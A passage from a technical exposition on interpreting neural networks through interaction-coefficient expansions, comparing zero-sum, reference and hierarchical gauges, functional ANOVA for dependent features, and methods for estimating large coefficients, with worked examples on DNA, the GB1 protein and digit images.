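Every row and column of the new table sums to zero. The step subtracts $r_{ij}^{\alpha} + r_{ji}^{\beta} - m_{ij}$ from the pair's contribution, so the same amount must be added elsewhere to keep the outputs unchanged. The row average $r_{ij}^{\alpha}$ depends only on feature $i$, so it is added to the single-feature coefficients of $i$. Likewise, the column average $r_{ji}^{\beta}$ is added to those of $j$, and $-m_{ij}$ is added to the constant.

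After collecting the row averages from all its pairs, feature $i$ has the coefficients

$$A_i^{\alpha} = W_i^{\alpha} + \sum_{j\neq i} r_{ij}^{\alpha}.$$

These don't average to zero yet. Subtracting their average $\bar A_i$ and moving it to the constant completes the conversion:

$$\hat W_i^{\alpha} = A_i^{\alpha} - \bar A_i, \qquad \hat W = W + \sum_i \bar A_i - \sum_{i<j} m_{ij}.$$

The formulas in the 2021 paper differ from these. Its rule for single features stops at $A_i^{\alpha}$, so the results violate the zero-sum condition that the paper states. Its rule for the constant also omits dividing one sum by the number of categories. Decelle, Navas Gómez and Seoane (2025) give a correctly centred version in *Inferring higher-order couplings with neural networks*.

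For the original toy unit, the pair table of positions 1 and 2 has sixteen entries, of which only GA is nonzero, at −0.559. The G row and the A column each average −0.140, and the whole table averages −0.035. The new coefficient for GA is therefore $-0.559 + 0.140 + 0.140 - 0.035 = -0.315$. The coefficient for G in position 1 falls from 0.762 to 0.622, while those for A, C and T remain 0. The printed rule would stop here. These four coefficients average 0.155, and centring them gives 0.466 for G and −0.155 for each of the other letters. Position 2 works the same way, and the constant becomes 0.346, the average output over all 64 sequences. The altered unit gives exactly the same numbers, although its zero-vector expansion looked very different.

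When the polynomial includes higher-order interactions, the conversion has to start with the highest order, because centring each table moves its averages into the order below. Statisticians use the same procedure on other models. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) apply it to models made of decision trees in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* and call it "mass-moving". They found that single-feature effects read from such models before and after the conversion could contradict each other, even though the predictions were identical.

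### One formula, with a distribution that sets the gauge

Decelle and her or his colleagues' formula reaches the same result without any zero-vector coefficients.

 For a set $S$ of features with chosen categories $\boldsymbol\mu$, the coefficient is

$$W_S^{\boldsymbol\mu} = \sum_{K\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|K|}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf u\sim G}\left[f(\mathbf u \text{ with the features in } K \text{ set to } \boldsymbol\mu)\right].$$

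Here $G$ is a probability distribution over valid inputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs $\mathbf u$ drawn from it. The coefficient for the pair GA is computed from four averages of the network's output over random sequences drawn from $G$: with both letters written into each sequence, with only the G, with only the A, and with no change. The coefficient is the first average minus the second and third, plus the fourth.

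This is Möbius inversion again, with averages in place of single outputs. The signs cancel as before, so for any input the terms add up to the average output with all features overwritten, which is the output for that input. The sum is therefore exact for every choice of $G$. Decelle and colleagues wrote the formula for the logarithm of a probability, but their proof works for any function of categories, including a logit.

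The choice of $G$ determines the gauge. If $G$ always returns the same input, the result is the reference gauge. Its constant is the output for that input, and its other coefficients measure changes from that output. If $G$ makes all valid inputs equally likely, the result is the zero-sum gauge. The zero-vector expansion has the same form as a reference gauge, but its starting point, the zero vector, is not a valid input.

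The averages can require a lot of computation, since a protein with 100 positions has $20^{100}$ possible sequences. For short inputs, one can run the network on every possible input. Martí-Gómez and colleagues' software then takes one feature at a time, storing the average over its categories under the wild card and each category's deviation from that average under the category. It converted the $4^9 = 262{,}144$ outputs of a model for nine-letter RNA sequences into 1,953,125 coefficients, and it handles models of this size in seconds.

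For longer inputs, one can average over a random sample. Decelle and colleagues found a faster way for restricted Boltzmann machines. The total input to a hidden unit from many random features roughly follows a normal distribution, so they replaced the enormous sum with a one-dimensional integral evaluated at about 20 points. They tested this on data from a simulated chain of 51 three-state particles with known couplings of 0.2 and recovered the pair couplings with a typical error of 0.009. A classifier's hidden units also sum weighted inputs, so the same approximation should apply to a network with one hidden layer.

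### Functional ANOVA and shares of variance

If $G$ treats the features as independent, the formula gives the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). Ferrere and colleagues write its terms as alternating sums of conditional averages, which are averages over all inputs that share certain categories. The two formulas agree when features are independent, because averaging over the inputs that already have a G in position 1 gives the same result as writing a G into position 1 of every input and then averaging. They can disagree when features depend on each other.

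Each term of the functional ANOVA averages to zero over any one of its features, weighted by how often each category occurs. This makes the variance of the output split neatly. Take two different terms. One of them must involve a feature that the other lacks, and averaging their product over that feature gives zero. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \sum_{S\neq\varnothing}\;\sum_{\boldsymbol\mu} p(\boldsymbol\mu)\left(\hat W_S^{\boldsymbol\mu}\right)^2,$$

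where $p(\boldsymbol\mu)$ is the probability of that combination of categories.

Suppose all eight inputs to the network $f = 2\tanh(x_1+x_2+x_3)$ from the previous section are equally likely, and each bit has one coefficient for "on" and one for "off". The average output is 1.842 when a given bit is on and 1.244 when it is off. Subtracting the overall average of 1.543 gives coefficients of 0.299 for "on" and −0.299 for "off". The next table lists the coefficients in several gauges when all the bits involved are on, except in the second row, which measures the effect of switching bits off.

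| Gauge | Constant | Single bit | Pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference input 000 (zero-vector) | 0 | 1.523 | −1.118 | 0.776 |
| Reference input 111 | 1.990 | −0.062 | −0.343 | −0.776 |
| Zero-sum | 1.543 | 0.299 | −0.183 | 0.097 |
| Zero-sum, after dropping the triple | 1.446 | 0.202 | −0.280 | – |

Starting from 000, switching one bit on has a large effect, but starting from 111, where the unit is close to its maximum, switching one bit off has little effect. The zero-sum coefficients average over both situations. Their squares give variances of 0.269 for the three single bits together, 0.100 for the three pairs and 0.009 for the triple, which are 71, 26 and 2.5 percent of the total.

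The low orders now also approximate the network much better. The zero-vector sum, cut off after the first order, has a mean squared error of 1.30 over the eight inputs. That is more than three times the variance of the output, so predicting the average every time would do better. The first-order zero-sum expansion has an error of 0.11. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) point out in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* that, in general, no other sum of the same order captures more of the variance when all inputs are equally likely.

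The last row of the table shows the result of dropping the third order before fixing the gauge, as Zamuner and De Los Rios did in all their examples. The single-bit coefficient is 0.202 because it lacks the 0.097 that fixing the gauge first would have transferred from the triple. The pair coefficient is too large, and pairs appear to account for 66 percent of the variance instead of 26.

The two physicists acknowledge that one should in theory start from the highest order, but report that higher orders had little effect on the lower ones in practice. This can hold for a network whose hidden units stay far from their limits. In the ten-bit version of the example, however, ignoring the higher orders gives a single-bit coefficient of −1.75, when the correct value is 0.008. Averaging outputs over random valid inputs avoids this error because it gives the low-order coefficients directly, without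 dropping any terms.

### Hierarchical gauges and the GB1 protein

The uniform distribution is a natural default, but most random protein sequences do nothing useful, and a biologist may care more about sequences that work. Posfai and colleagues describe a family of hierarchical gauges, one for every distribution that treats positions as independent. The uniform distribution gives the zero-sum gauge, and the reference gauge is the limit as the distribution concentrates on a single sequence. Converting to a hierarchical gauge also preserves truncation, so a model with no terms above second order still has none afterward. What they call the trivial gauge doesn't preserve truncation, because its only nonzero coefficients are the highest-order ones, which list the output for each sequence.

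Posfai and colleagues demonstrated the hierarchical gauges on GB1, a part of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. An earlier experiment had measured binding for nearly all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at positions 39, 40, 41 and 54. The measurements are on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of 2. They fitted a model with single-position and pair terms, which explained 82% of the variance in the measurements, and then expressed the same model in four gauges.

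In the zero-sum gauge, the constant is −4.68, the average score over all variants. The natural sequence, with valine, aspartate, glycine and valine at the four positions, scores 4.47 higher. Its single amino acids contribute 2.32 of this difference and its pairs contribute 2.15. The largest pair contribution, 1.25, comes from glycine at position 41 with valine at position 54.

Each of the other three gauges uses a distribution that is uniform within a region of well-binding sequences and zero outside it. Sequences in one region have leucine or phenylalanine at position 41 and glycine at 54. Starting from this region, replacing the amino acid at 41 lowers the score by 3.39 on average, and replacing the one at 54 lowers it by 3.75. The pair coefficients between these replacements average +2.85, so making both lowers the score by about 4.3, not much more than making one. The pair coefficients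 are positive because the first replacement already destroys most of the binding, not because the two new amino acids cooperate.

A mutation's apparent importance also depends on the region. Changing position 54 to glycine has little effect on average among sequences with glycine at 41, but it is harmful in the region with cysteine or alanine at 41 and alanine at 54. When Posfai and colleagues dropped all the pair terms, each of the four simplified models was the most accurate on sequences from its own distribution. A region-specific gauge therefore gives a simple description that is accurate within its region, and the zero-sum gauge gives the best simple description of sequence space as a whole.

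### Parity, AND and the appearance of simplicity

Biologists have argued about which gauge to use when judging how complicated proteins are. Park and colleagues analysed 20 sets of protein measurements using averages over all sequences, which is equivalent to the zero-sum gauge when the data are complete. Their model, with terms for single amino acids and pairs plus a simple curve to account for the limits of the measurements, explained a median of 96% of the variance. Park and colleagues concluded that proteins are simpler than earlier studies had suggested, and said that the reference gauge spreads measurement noise and local peculiarities into high-order terms.

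Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, replied that many of the earlier studies had fitted the same function and only described it differently. A model of a given order fitted by least squares makes the same predictions in both gauges. The predictions can differ if the fit also penalises large coefficients, because the size of a coefficient depends on the gauge. The gauge also affects accuracy when the higher-order terms of an exact expansion are discarded, as Zamuner and De Los Rios do. Dupic and colleagues also object to measuring importance by variance. In their simulations, third-order coefficients had the same total size as those of the first and second orders, yet adding them barely increased the variance explained.

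The argument about noise mostly doesn't apply to neural networks, since one can compute their outputs almost exactly, but the question of interpretation remains. Dupic and colleagues prefer a reference sequence for questions such as how an antibody evolves step by step from a known ancestor. There, a mutation's effect in that ancestor matters more than its average effect in other sequences.

Their smallest example is the AND function, which outputs 1 if two bits are both on and 0 otherwise. With bits coded as 0 and 1, AND is the single product $x_1x_2$. In the zero-sum gauge it is convenient to write $s_i = 2x_i - 1$, which is 1 for an "on" bit and −1 for an "off" bit. The same function then needs four terms:

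$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 s_1 + \tfrac14 s_2 + \tfrac14 s_1s_2 .$$

The first description contains only an interaction, while the second also has two single-bit effects of the same size. The contrast grows with more bits, because an AND of $d$ bits has $2^d$ nonzero coefficients in the second coding (*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, 2026). With ten bits, there are 1,024 coefficients of 1/1,024 each, and the first two orders together account for only 5% of the variance. The zero-sum gauge gives the best truncation on average over all inputs, but for this function even the best low-order approximation is poor.

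Parity behaves the other way round. The parity function is 1 if an even number of bits are on and −1 if the number is odd. In the $\pm1$ coding it is a single product of all the $s_i$, up to a sign. The products of different sets of $s_i$ are exactly the functions that *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) uses as building blocks, and every function of such bits has a unique expansion in them. With bits coded as 0 and 1, however, parity becomes

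$$\prod_{i=1}^{d}(1-2x_i) = 1 - 2\sum_i x_i + 4\sum_{i<j}x_ix_j - \cdots$$

For ten bits this sum again has 1,024 terms, and its largest coefficient is 1,024, although the function only ever returns 1 or −1.

Even whether an interaction is called an AND or an OR depends on how the function is written. Since $x_1x_2$ equals $x_1 + x_2$ minus the OR of the two bits, anyone who finds an AND in a network can rewrite it as an OR with a negative sign plus two single-bit effects. Lengerich and colleagues show that in the zero-sum gauge, AND and OR have the same interaction with opposite signs and otherwise differ only in the constant. Therefore, although a short list of coefficients in one gauge is a useful description, it isn't evidence that the network computes with those terms.

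### A second freedom, in the outputs

All of this concerns the categories of the inputs. The softmax adds another freedom. Since only the differences between logits matter, one can add any function $h(\mathbf x)$ of the input to all of them:

$$\frac{e^{\,l_c(\mathbf x)+h(\mathbf x)}}{\sum_d e^{\,l_d(\mathbf x)+h(\mathbf x)}} = \frac{e^{\,l_c(\mathbf x)}}{\sum_d e^{\,l_d(\mathbf x)}} .$$

The function $h$ also has an expansion, and its coefficients add to those of every class. Any coefficient can therefore take any value, as long as the same term's coefficients in the other classes shift by the same amount.

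The zero-sum gauge over input categories doesn't remove this freedom. Suppose a white pixel adds 3 to the logits of all ten digits and a black pixel adds nothing. The pixel has no effect on any probability, but after centring, its coefficients are 1.5 for white and −1.5 for black in every class. Zamuner and De Los Rios summarise a pixel's importance for a digit by summing the squares of its coefficients, so this pixel would score 4.5 for every digit.

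The remedy is to centre over the classes as well, by subtracting the average of the ten logits from each logit before computing the expansion. The pixel's coefficients then become zero. With two classes, this leaves one class with half the difference between the logits and the other with minus that amount. One can instead subtract the logit of a single reference class, in which case each coefficient describes the odds of a class against the reference class. Centring over classes and centring over input categories give the same result in either order.

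## Features that depend on each other and combinations absent from the data

The coefficients described so far depend partly on inputs absent from the training data. The zero-vector expansion uses invalid inputs, and the zero-sum gauge gives all valid inputs equal weight, however unlikely they are. For black-and-white images of digits, that means averaging over random patterns of pixels, almost none of which look like a digit. Ferrere and colleagues developed an alternative that weights inputs by how often they occur. It works well when every combination of categories occurs in the data. When many combinations are missing, as in most real data, several descriptions fit equally well, and one of the method's guarantees fails.

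### What training leaves undetermined

Some pixels near the edge of the digit images are black in every training image. If black is coded as 0, the weights on such a pixel never affect the training error, so plain gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. Both the zero-vector expansion and the zero-sum gauge still give the pixel a coefficient, which reflects only those starting values.

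Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* points out that a network trained on one-hot DNA can behave arbitrarily away from valid inputs and still do well on held-out sequences, because those are valid too. The same reasoning applies to valid combinations missing from both the training and test data.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling the pregnancy column to measure its importance makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. In a simulation, they also trained 100 small networks on two strongly correlated numerical features, only one of which affected the outcome. The networks' predictions differed much more away from the data than near it, so an explanation that relies on predictions away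 from the data depends on which network was trained.

How much this matters varies between models. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) examines three models of Boston house prices. One is a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms, which is a second-order polynomial. A standard method explained its prediction for one house by mixing that house's features with those of other houses. The model predicted values near −1,000 for some of these mixtures, although the house's actual value was 8.8. A neural network trained on the same data was much less affected overall. Unrestricted shuffling still made one feature look about four times as important as shuffling that respected the correlations did, but the feature was among the most important either way.

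### The conditions for dependent features

Ferrere and colleagues build on a definition that the statistician Giles Hooker proposed in 2007, the generalised functional ANOVA. It splits the output into terms $f_S$, one for each set $S$ of features, and requires that

$$\sum_{\mathbf x} p(\mathbf x)\, f_S(\mathbf x_S)\, g(\mathbf x_T) = 0$$

for every smaller set $T$ contained in $S$ and every function $g$ of the features in $T$. Here $p(\mathbf x)$ is the probability of input $\mathbf x$, and $\mathbf x_S$ lists its categories for the features in $S$. For a pair of DNA positions, the condition means that the pair term must average to zero over all sequences with a G in the first position, weighted by how often they occur, and likewise for every other letter in either position. No function of a single position can then account for any part of the pair term.

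The condition does not apply to two sets when neither contains the other. The terms for features 1 and 2 can therefore be correlated, and the variances of the terms no longer add up to the variance of the output.

The alternating sum of conditional averages from the previous section satisfies these conditions when features are independent, but it can produce interactions that don't exist when they are dependent. Suppose two bits are equal 80% of the time, with probability 0.4 each for 00 and 11 and 0.1 each for 01 and 10. Let the output be $x_1+x_2$, which has no interaction. Its average is 1 overall but 1.8 among inputs with $x_1=1$, because the second bit is usually 1 as well. The formula therefore assigns the first bit an effect of 0.8, and likewise the second. For the input 11, the overall average and these two effects add up to 2.6, so the formula needs an interaction of −0.6 to give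 the true output of 2.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) derives the same distortion for linear functions of correlated, normally distributed features. Writing categories into random inputs regardless of the other features avoids this distortion, but the model then has to process combinations that may be absent from its training data. The generalised conditions avoid both problems here, giving each bit 0.5 when it is on and −0.5 when it is off, with no interaction.

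### Dividing by the probability

Hooker's definition doesn't include a formula for the terms. For categorical inputs, Ferrere and colleagues build them from simple functions. Number the categories of each feature and let $n_i$ be the last category of feature $i$. For each set $S$ and each choice $\mathbf z$ of categories other than the last, define

$$\psi_S^{\mathbf z}(\mathbf x) = \frac{1}{p_S(\mathbf x_S)} \prod_{i\in S}\bigl([x_i = z_i] - [x_i = n_i]\bigr).$$

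A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. $p_S(\mathbf x_S)$ is the probability of the combination of categories $\mathbf x_S$. The product is always 1, −1 or 0.

The functions satisfy the conditions because each value is divided by its probability. Taking an average multiplies each value by that same probability, which cancels the division and leaves only the signs. For a pair of bits with the first bit fixed, the signs are +1 and −1, so they add up to zero however strongly the bits depend on each other.

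For three DNA letters there are 64 of these functions (1 constant, 9 for single positions, 27 for pairs and 27 for triples), as many as there are possible sequences. So if all 64 sequences occur, there is exactly one way to write the network's output as a weighted sum of these functions.

The AND function from the previous section shows how to find the weights. With the same probabilities as before, the four functions have these values:

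| Input | Probability | Constant | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Pair | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −10 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 2.5 | 1 |

Multiplying any two of these columns together and averaging with the given probabilities fills a matrix. Doing the same with each column and the output gives the right-hand side of a linear system for the four weights:

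$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&4&2.4&0\\0&2.4&4&0\\0&0&0&25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}c_\varnothing\\c_1\\c_2\\c_{12}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\-0.8\\-0.8\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of 2.4 come from the correlation between the two bits and would be zero if the bits were independent. The solution is $c_\varnothing = 0.4$, $c_1 = c_2 = -0.125$ and $c_{12} = 0.04$. Multiplying each weight by its column gives the terms. The constant is 0.4, each bit contributes 0.25 when on and −0.25 when off, and the pair contributes 0.1 when the bits are equal and −0.4 when they differ.

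In the zero-sum gauge the single-bit terms are the same, but the constant is 0.25 and the pair contributes 0.25 or −0.25. Taking the dependence into account makes the interaction smaller on the common inputs and larger on the rare ones. Since all four inputs occur, the result is another gauge, and its terms add up to the AND function on every input.

### When combinations never occur

Ferrere and colleagues give two small examples of what changes when some input combinations never occur. In the first, two bits are always equal, so only 00 and 11 occur. Suppose the output is 0 for 00 and 3 for 11. One can write this as $3x_1$, as $3x_2$, or as $10x_1 - 7x_2$. All three satisfy the orthogonality conditions once their terms are centred, so the choice of how much of the output to attribute to each feature is arbitrary.

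The three formulas could also describe three different networks. These networks give the same outputs on all the data, but for the input 10 they return 3, 0 and 10. No method that uses only inputs that occur in the data can tell them apart.

In the second example, the input 11 never occurs, so the product $x_1x_2$ is always zero and an interaction term is redundant. A constant plus one term per bit can reproduce any function of the three remaining inputs. For example, OR outputs 1 if at least one bit is on, and exclusive OR outputs 1 if exactly one is. Both equal $x_1+x_2$ on these three inputs and differ only on 11.

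To choose among the many possible descriptions, Ferrere and colleagues use a greedy procedure:

1. List the functions in order: the constant, then those for single features, then pairs, and so on.
2. Go down the list and keep a function only if no weighted sum of those already kept reproduces it on the inputs that occur.
3. Stop when the number of functions kept equals the number of distinct inputs.
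4. Solve the linear system for the functions kept.

This favours simple descriptions, but it makes the result depend on column order. If two features are identical, their entire effect is attributed to the one listed first.

Their synthetic test shows this with five features. $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$ are independent and take the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, $X_3$ always equals $X_2$, and $X_5$ is always 1. The function to explain is the sign of $X_1 - X_2 + 0.5X_3$, or 0 when that sum is zero. As expected, the procedure kept no function that involves $X_3$ or $X_5$ and gave $X_4$ a weight of zero. $X_1$ accounted for 78% of the variance, while $X_2$ and the interaction between $X_1$ and $X_2$ accounted for 11% each.

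This description is exact on the data but incomplete for the formula, because $X_3$ affects the sum in the opposite direction to $X_2$. For the unseen input $X_1=0$, $X_2=0$, $X_3=2$, the formula returns 1, but the decomposition does not include $X_3$ and gives 0.

### A gap in the guarantee

Ferrere and colleagues state that their terms satisfy the orthogonality conditions for any distribution, including those with missing combinations, but their second example contradicts this. When the input 11 never occurs, the pair function takes the signs +1, −1 and −1 on the three remaining inputs, so its average is −1 instead of 0. The proof relies on terms with opposite signs cancelling, which works only if both corresponding combinations occur.

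In that example the greedy procedure discards the faulty function, but it doesn't always. Suppose two features have three categories each, and the combination of their first categories never occurs. The pair function for those categories again averages −1, and no sum of single-feature terms can reproduce it. If the procedure goes through the categories in numerical order, it keeps this function, and the resulting pair term need not satisfy the conditions. Ferrere and colleagues checked orthogonality numerically and found errors of only about $10^{-16}$, but they used synthetic data chosen so that no combinations were missing.

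The gap affects only terms with two or more features, because a single-feature function only has to average to zero, and it always does. The gap can also be repaired. With two features, for example, one can fit the best sum of single-feature terms by least squares, weighting inputs by their probability, and define the interaction as the remainder. This remainder satisfies the conditions by construction, even when some combinations are missing.

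Earlier theorems avoided the difficulty through their assumptions. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) requires every combination to have at least a fixed fraction of the probability it would have if its parts were independent, so no combination can be missing. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) makes a weaker assumption that rules out $X_1 = X_2$ but would allow 11 to be missing. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026), by Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, extends this work to continuous inputs and again requires a probability density above some positive number everywhere.

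### Costs and limits

When the data contain every combination, the linear system has one equation per combination, and Ferrere and colleagues put the practical limit at around 10,000 combinations. A data set with 12,960 combinations took them 54 seconds on a laptop. When the data are sparse, the greedy search becomes the bottleneck. In the worst case, the amount of computation it needs grows with the number of possible combinations times the square of the number of distinct inputs.

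In practice, the procedure stops early, after a fixed number of functions. For a mushroom data set with 22 features, about $10^{14}$ possible combinations and 8,124 observed ones, it kept 86 functions and took 0.3 seconds. Single-feature terms were enough for the mushroom data but explained almost nothing in a model of poker hands. For the digit images, the search covered only interactions among neighbouring pixels, which excludes any interaction between distant parts of a digit. With that restriction, 10,000 functions took 15 minutes.

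Another weakness is how the method estimates probabilities. The true distribution is unknown, so the method uses frequencies in the data and treats any combination missing from the sample as impossible. The poker data set contains 25,000 of the about 312 million possible hands of five cards in order. A hand with the same card twice is impossible, but the model could later receive nearly any of the other missing hands. If a new hand contains a combination that is used by one of the kept functions but missing from the data, that function divides by zero and the decomposition has no value for the hand.

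### All possible inputs or only those that occur

Ferrere and colleagues justify using observed frequencies by noting that the model learned from the observed data, not the true distribution. That is a good reason to distrust what the model does outside that data, but not to omit that behaviour from an explanation, since people deploy models on new data.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same dispute over Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that averaging only over inputs that match the observed ones confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that breaking the dependence between features evaluates the model at points that never occur and inflates the importance of correlated features.

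Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. A loan applicant, for example, wants to know what would change the bank's decision. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by importance, and set the top features to their average values one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the version that breaks the dependence between features. The other version spreads importance to correlated features that the model may not use. In a model of mortality, it gave importance to body mass index, which was not an input.

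For scientific discovery they reached the opposite conclusion. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The explanation that accounts for dependence between genes recovered more of the 40, because the model had used some genes from correlated groups and left out others that were equally informative. But training a different linear model, one that spreads its weights over correlated genes, helped about as much and took seconds, while the explanation that accounts for dependence took six hours.

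Examining inputs far from the data can also be useful. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) notes that once a model is in use, users and regulators may want to know how it handles hypothetical cases, including unrealistic ones. For example, the differences between the three networks that agreed whenever $x_1 = x_2$ would matter if a change in data collection broke that equality.

For the expansion of Zamuner and De Los Rios, how much the network's response to an unseen input should shape an explanation depends on the kind of input. A DNA position with no letter can't occur unless the encoding allows for unknown letters, so there is little reason to let the response to it shape an explanation. An unseen but possible sequence matters more, especially to someone who wants to use the network to design new proteins. The zero-sum gauge at least describes what the network would do with such a sequence,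 even if nothing in the data supports it. To find out which coefficients the data do support, one can train several networks from different random starting weights and compare their coefficients in the same gauge. If a coefficient changes a lot between networks whose predictions on real inputs barely differ, it mostly describes behaviour that training did not determine.

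## Finding the large coefficients when there are too many to compute

The black-and-white digit images have 784 pixels, which form 306,936 pairs. If each pixel is a feature with two categories, each pair has four coefficients per class, for a total of about 1.2 million per class. The 80 million triples have eight coefficients each, or 640 million per class. In the zero-sum gauge, the coefficients of a pair or triple differ only in sign for a given class, so one number determines them all. But that number is an average over all $2^{784}$ (about $10^{236}$) possible images, so it has to be estimated. If only a few coefficients are large, one can search for those and ignore the rest.

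### Averages over random inputs

*Interpretable pairwise distillations for generative protein sequence models* (Feinauer, Meynard-Piganeau and Lucibello, 2022) estimates the averages needed to compute the zero-sum coefficients from a random sample of valid inputs. Its models assign a probability to every protein sequence, but the method works equally well for a logit. For the DNA pair GA, one can average over the sampled inputs that already have both letters instead of writing them into every input.

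The calculation is even simpler when each pixel is either black or white. Let $s_i$ be 1 if pixel $i$ is white and −1 if it is black. The coefficient for two white pixels $i$ and $j$ is the average of $f s_i s_j$, and the coefficient for three is the average of $f s_i s_j s_k$. We can estimate all of these coefficients from the same sample of images.

The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture. Its weakness is sampling error. If the logit has a standard deviation of 1 over random images, a million images give each coefficient a standard error of about 0.001. That is enough to find a coefficient of 0.1, but many coefficients may be far smaller. If the pairs together account for 10% of the variance, spread evenly, each coefficient is about 0.0006, and reducing the standard error to that size takes 3.1 million images. For triples that together account for 1%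 of the variance, also spread evenly, the same calculation gives 8 billion images. Sampling error also produces false discoveries. Even if none of the 306,936 pairs interacted, the largest estimate would typically be nearly five standard errors from zero.

Proteins need larger samples because a given pair of amino acids appears at two given positions in only one of every 400 random sequences. A sample of a million sequences therefore contains only 2,500 for estimating each pair coefficient.

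Comparing images that differ only in the two pixels of interest can reduce the error. One runs the network on a random background image with the two pixels in all four combinations, then computes the same alternating sum as in Möbius inversion. Every term that doesn't involve both pixels cancels, and a quarter of the result estimates the coefficient for two white pixels. Covering all pairs takes 307,721 runs per background, as many as for the zero-vector expansion, which uses only the black image as background. Averaging over many random backgrounds gives the zero-sum gauge instead.

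Both versions give equal weight to all valid inputs. Feinauer and colleagues also wanted second-order models that were accurate on realistic sequences. There is generally no simple formula based on averages for such models, so they drew 10 million sequences from the original model and fitted up to 1.3 million coefficients by gradient descent. Some amino acids might never appear at some positions in such a sample, so they replaced 1% of the sequences with uniformly random ones. In most cases, the resulting models reproduced the original's outputs on natural sequences much better than models based on uniform samples did.

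### Replacing the sum with an integral

Sampling may be unnecessary for a network with one hidden layer. Over random images, a hidden unit's total input is a sum of hundreds of independent contributions, so it roughly follows a normal distribution. The one-dimensional integral of Decelle and colleagues can therefore replace the average over all images.

To apply their method to a classifier, one first shifts the weights of each hidden unit so that they average to zero over the categories of every feature, and adjusts the bias to compensate. For features $i$ and $j$ with categories $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the average output of hidden unit $k$ is then approximately

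$$T_k^{\alpha\beta} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi\left(b_k + w_{k,i}^{\alpha} + w_{k,j}^{\beta} + \sigma_k z\right)\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \sum_{l\neq i,j}\frac1q\sum_\mu \left(w_{k,l}^{\mu}\right)^2 .$$

Here $q$ is the number of categories per feature, and $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance that the other features contribute. We multiply each table $T_k$ by the unit's output weight and add up the results to get the average logit for each combination of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Centring the rows and columns of the summed table then gives the pair coefficients.

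For the digit network, which has 800 hidden units, computing all the pair coefficients with 20 integration points and four combinations per pair takes about 20 billion evaluations of tanh. Computing all the triple coefficients takes about 10 trillion. Decelle and colleagues report timings for a restricted Boltzmann machine with 1,000 hidden units, trained on a protein family with 112 positions and 21 states per position (20 amino acids and a gap). On one graphics card, all the pair coefficients took 27 seconds and all the triple coefficients took 3 hours and 20 minutes.

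The approximation fails when a few weights dominate. For example, a tanh unit with bias 1 might depend almost entirely on one pixel, with a weight of 3 for white and −3 for black. Its total input is close to either 4 or −2, so its average output is $(\tanh 4 + \tanh(-2))/2 \approx 0.02$. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts most of the totals between these two values, where the actual totals almost never fall, and gives an average output of 0.25.

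Decelle and colleagues handle such cases by finding the features with unusually large weights, summing over their categories explicitly and using the integral only for the rest. This corresponds to a mixture of normal distributions. Each feature treated this way multiplies the amount of computation by $q$, so the method works only if there are few of them.

In their simulated chain of particles, the correction lowered the typical error of the pair couplings only from 0.0088 to 0.0083, and for the protein family it did not change how well the couplings predicted contacts. They explain that the units with dominant weights mostly encode interactions among the dominant features. The formula already sums exactly over the features whose coefficient it computes, so it partly accounts for these units.

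The argument about independent contributions doesn't apply directly to deeper networks, because the inputs to a second hidden layer are outputs of the first, which all depend on the same pixels.

### Detecting higher orders without computing them

Even when every pair coefficient can be computed, there may be too many triples, so Decelle and colleagues devised a test that shows which pairs take part in higher-order interactions. It uses the same alternating sums over a background as the sampling method, but measures how much they vary as well as their average.

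If two features interact only as a pair, their interaction is the same for every background, so if it varies, some other feature must influence it. For two-valued features, the variance of the estimates over random backgrounds equals the sum of the squared zero-sum coefficients of all larger sets that contain the pair.

For example, in the network $f = 2\tanh(x_1+x_2+x_3)$, the estimate of the pair coefficient for the first two bits is −0.280 when the third bit is off and −0.086 when it is on. The average of the two estimates is the pair coefficient, −0.183, and their standard deviation is the absolute value of the triple coefficient, 0.097.

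With more than two categories, the test averages this variance over all combinations of categories and takes the square root. The simulated chain had 17 interacting triples of distant particles, and the test identified the pairs within them without computing any triple coefficients.

The test can narrow the search, although it doesn't identify the other features involved or how many there are. A large triple coefficient contributes to the variance of all three of its pairs, so only triples whose pairs all have a high variance need checking. If 1% of the pixel pairs had a high variance and were scattered at random, about 80 of the 80 million triples would need checking. In a real network the high-variance pairs would probably cluster, which would leave more triples to check.

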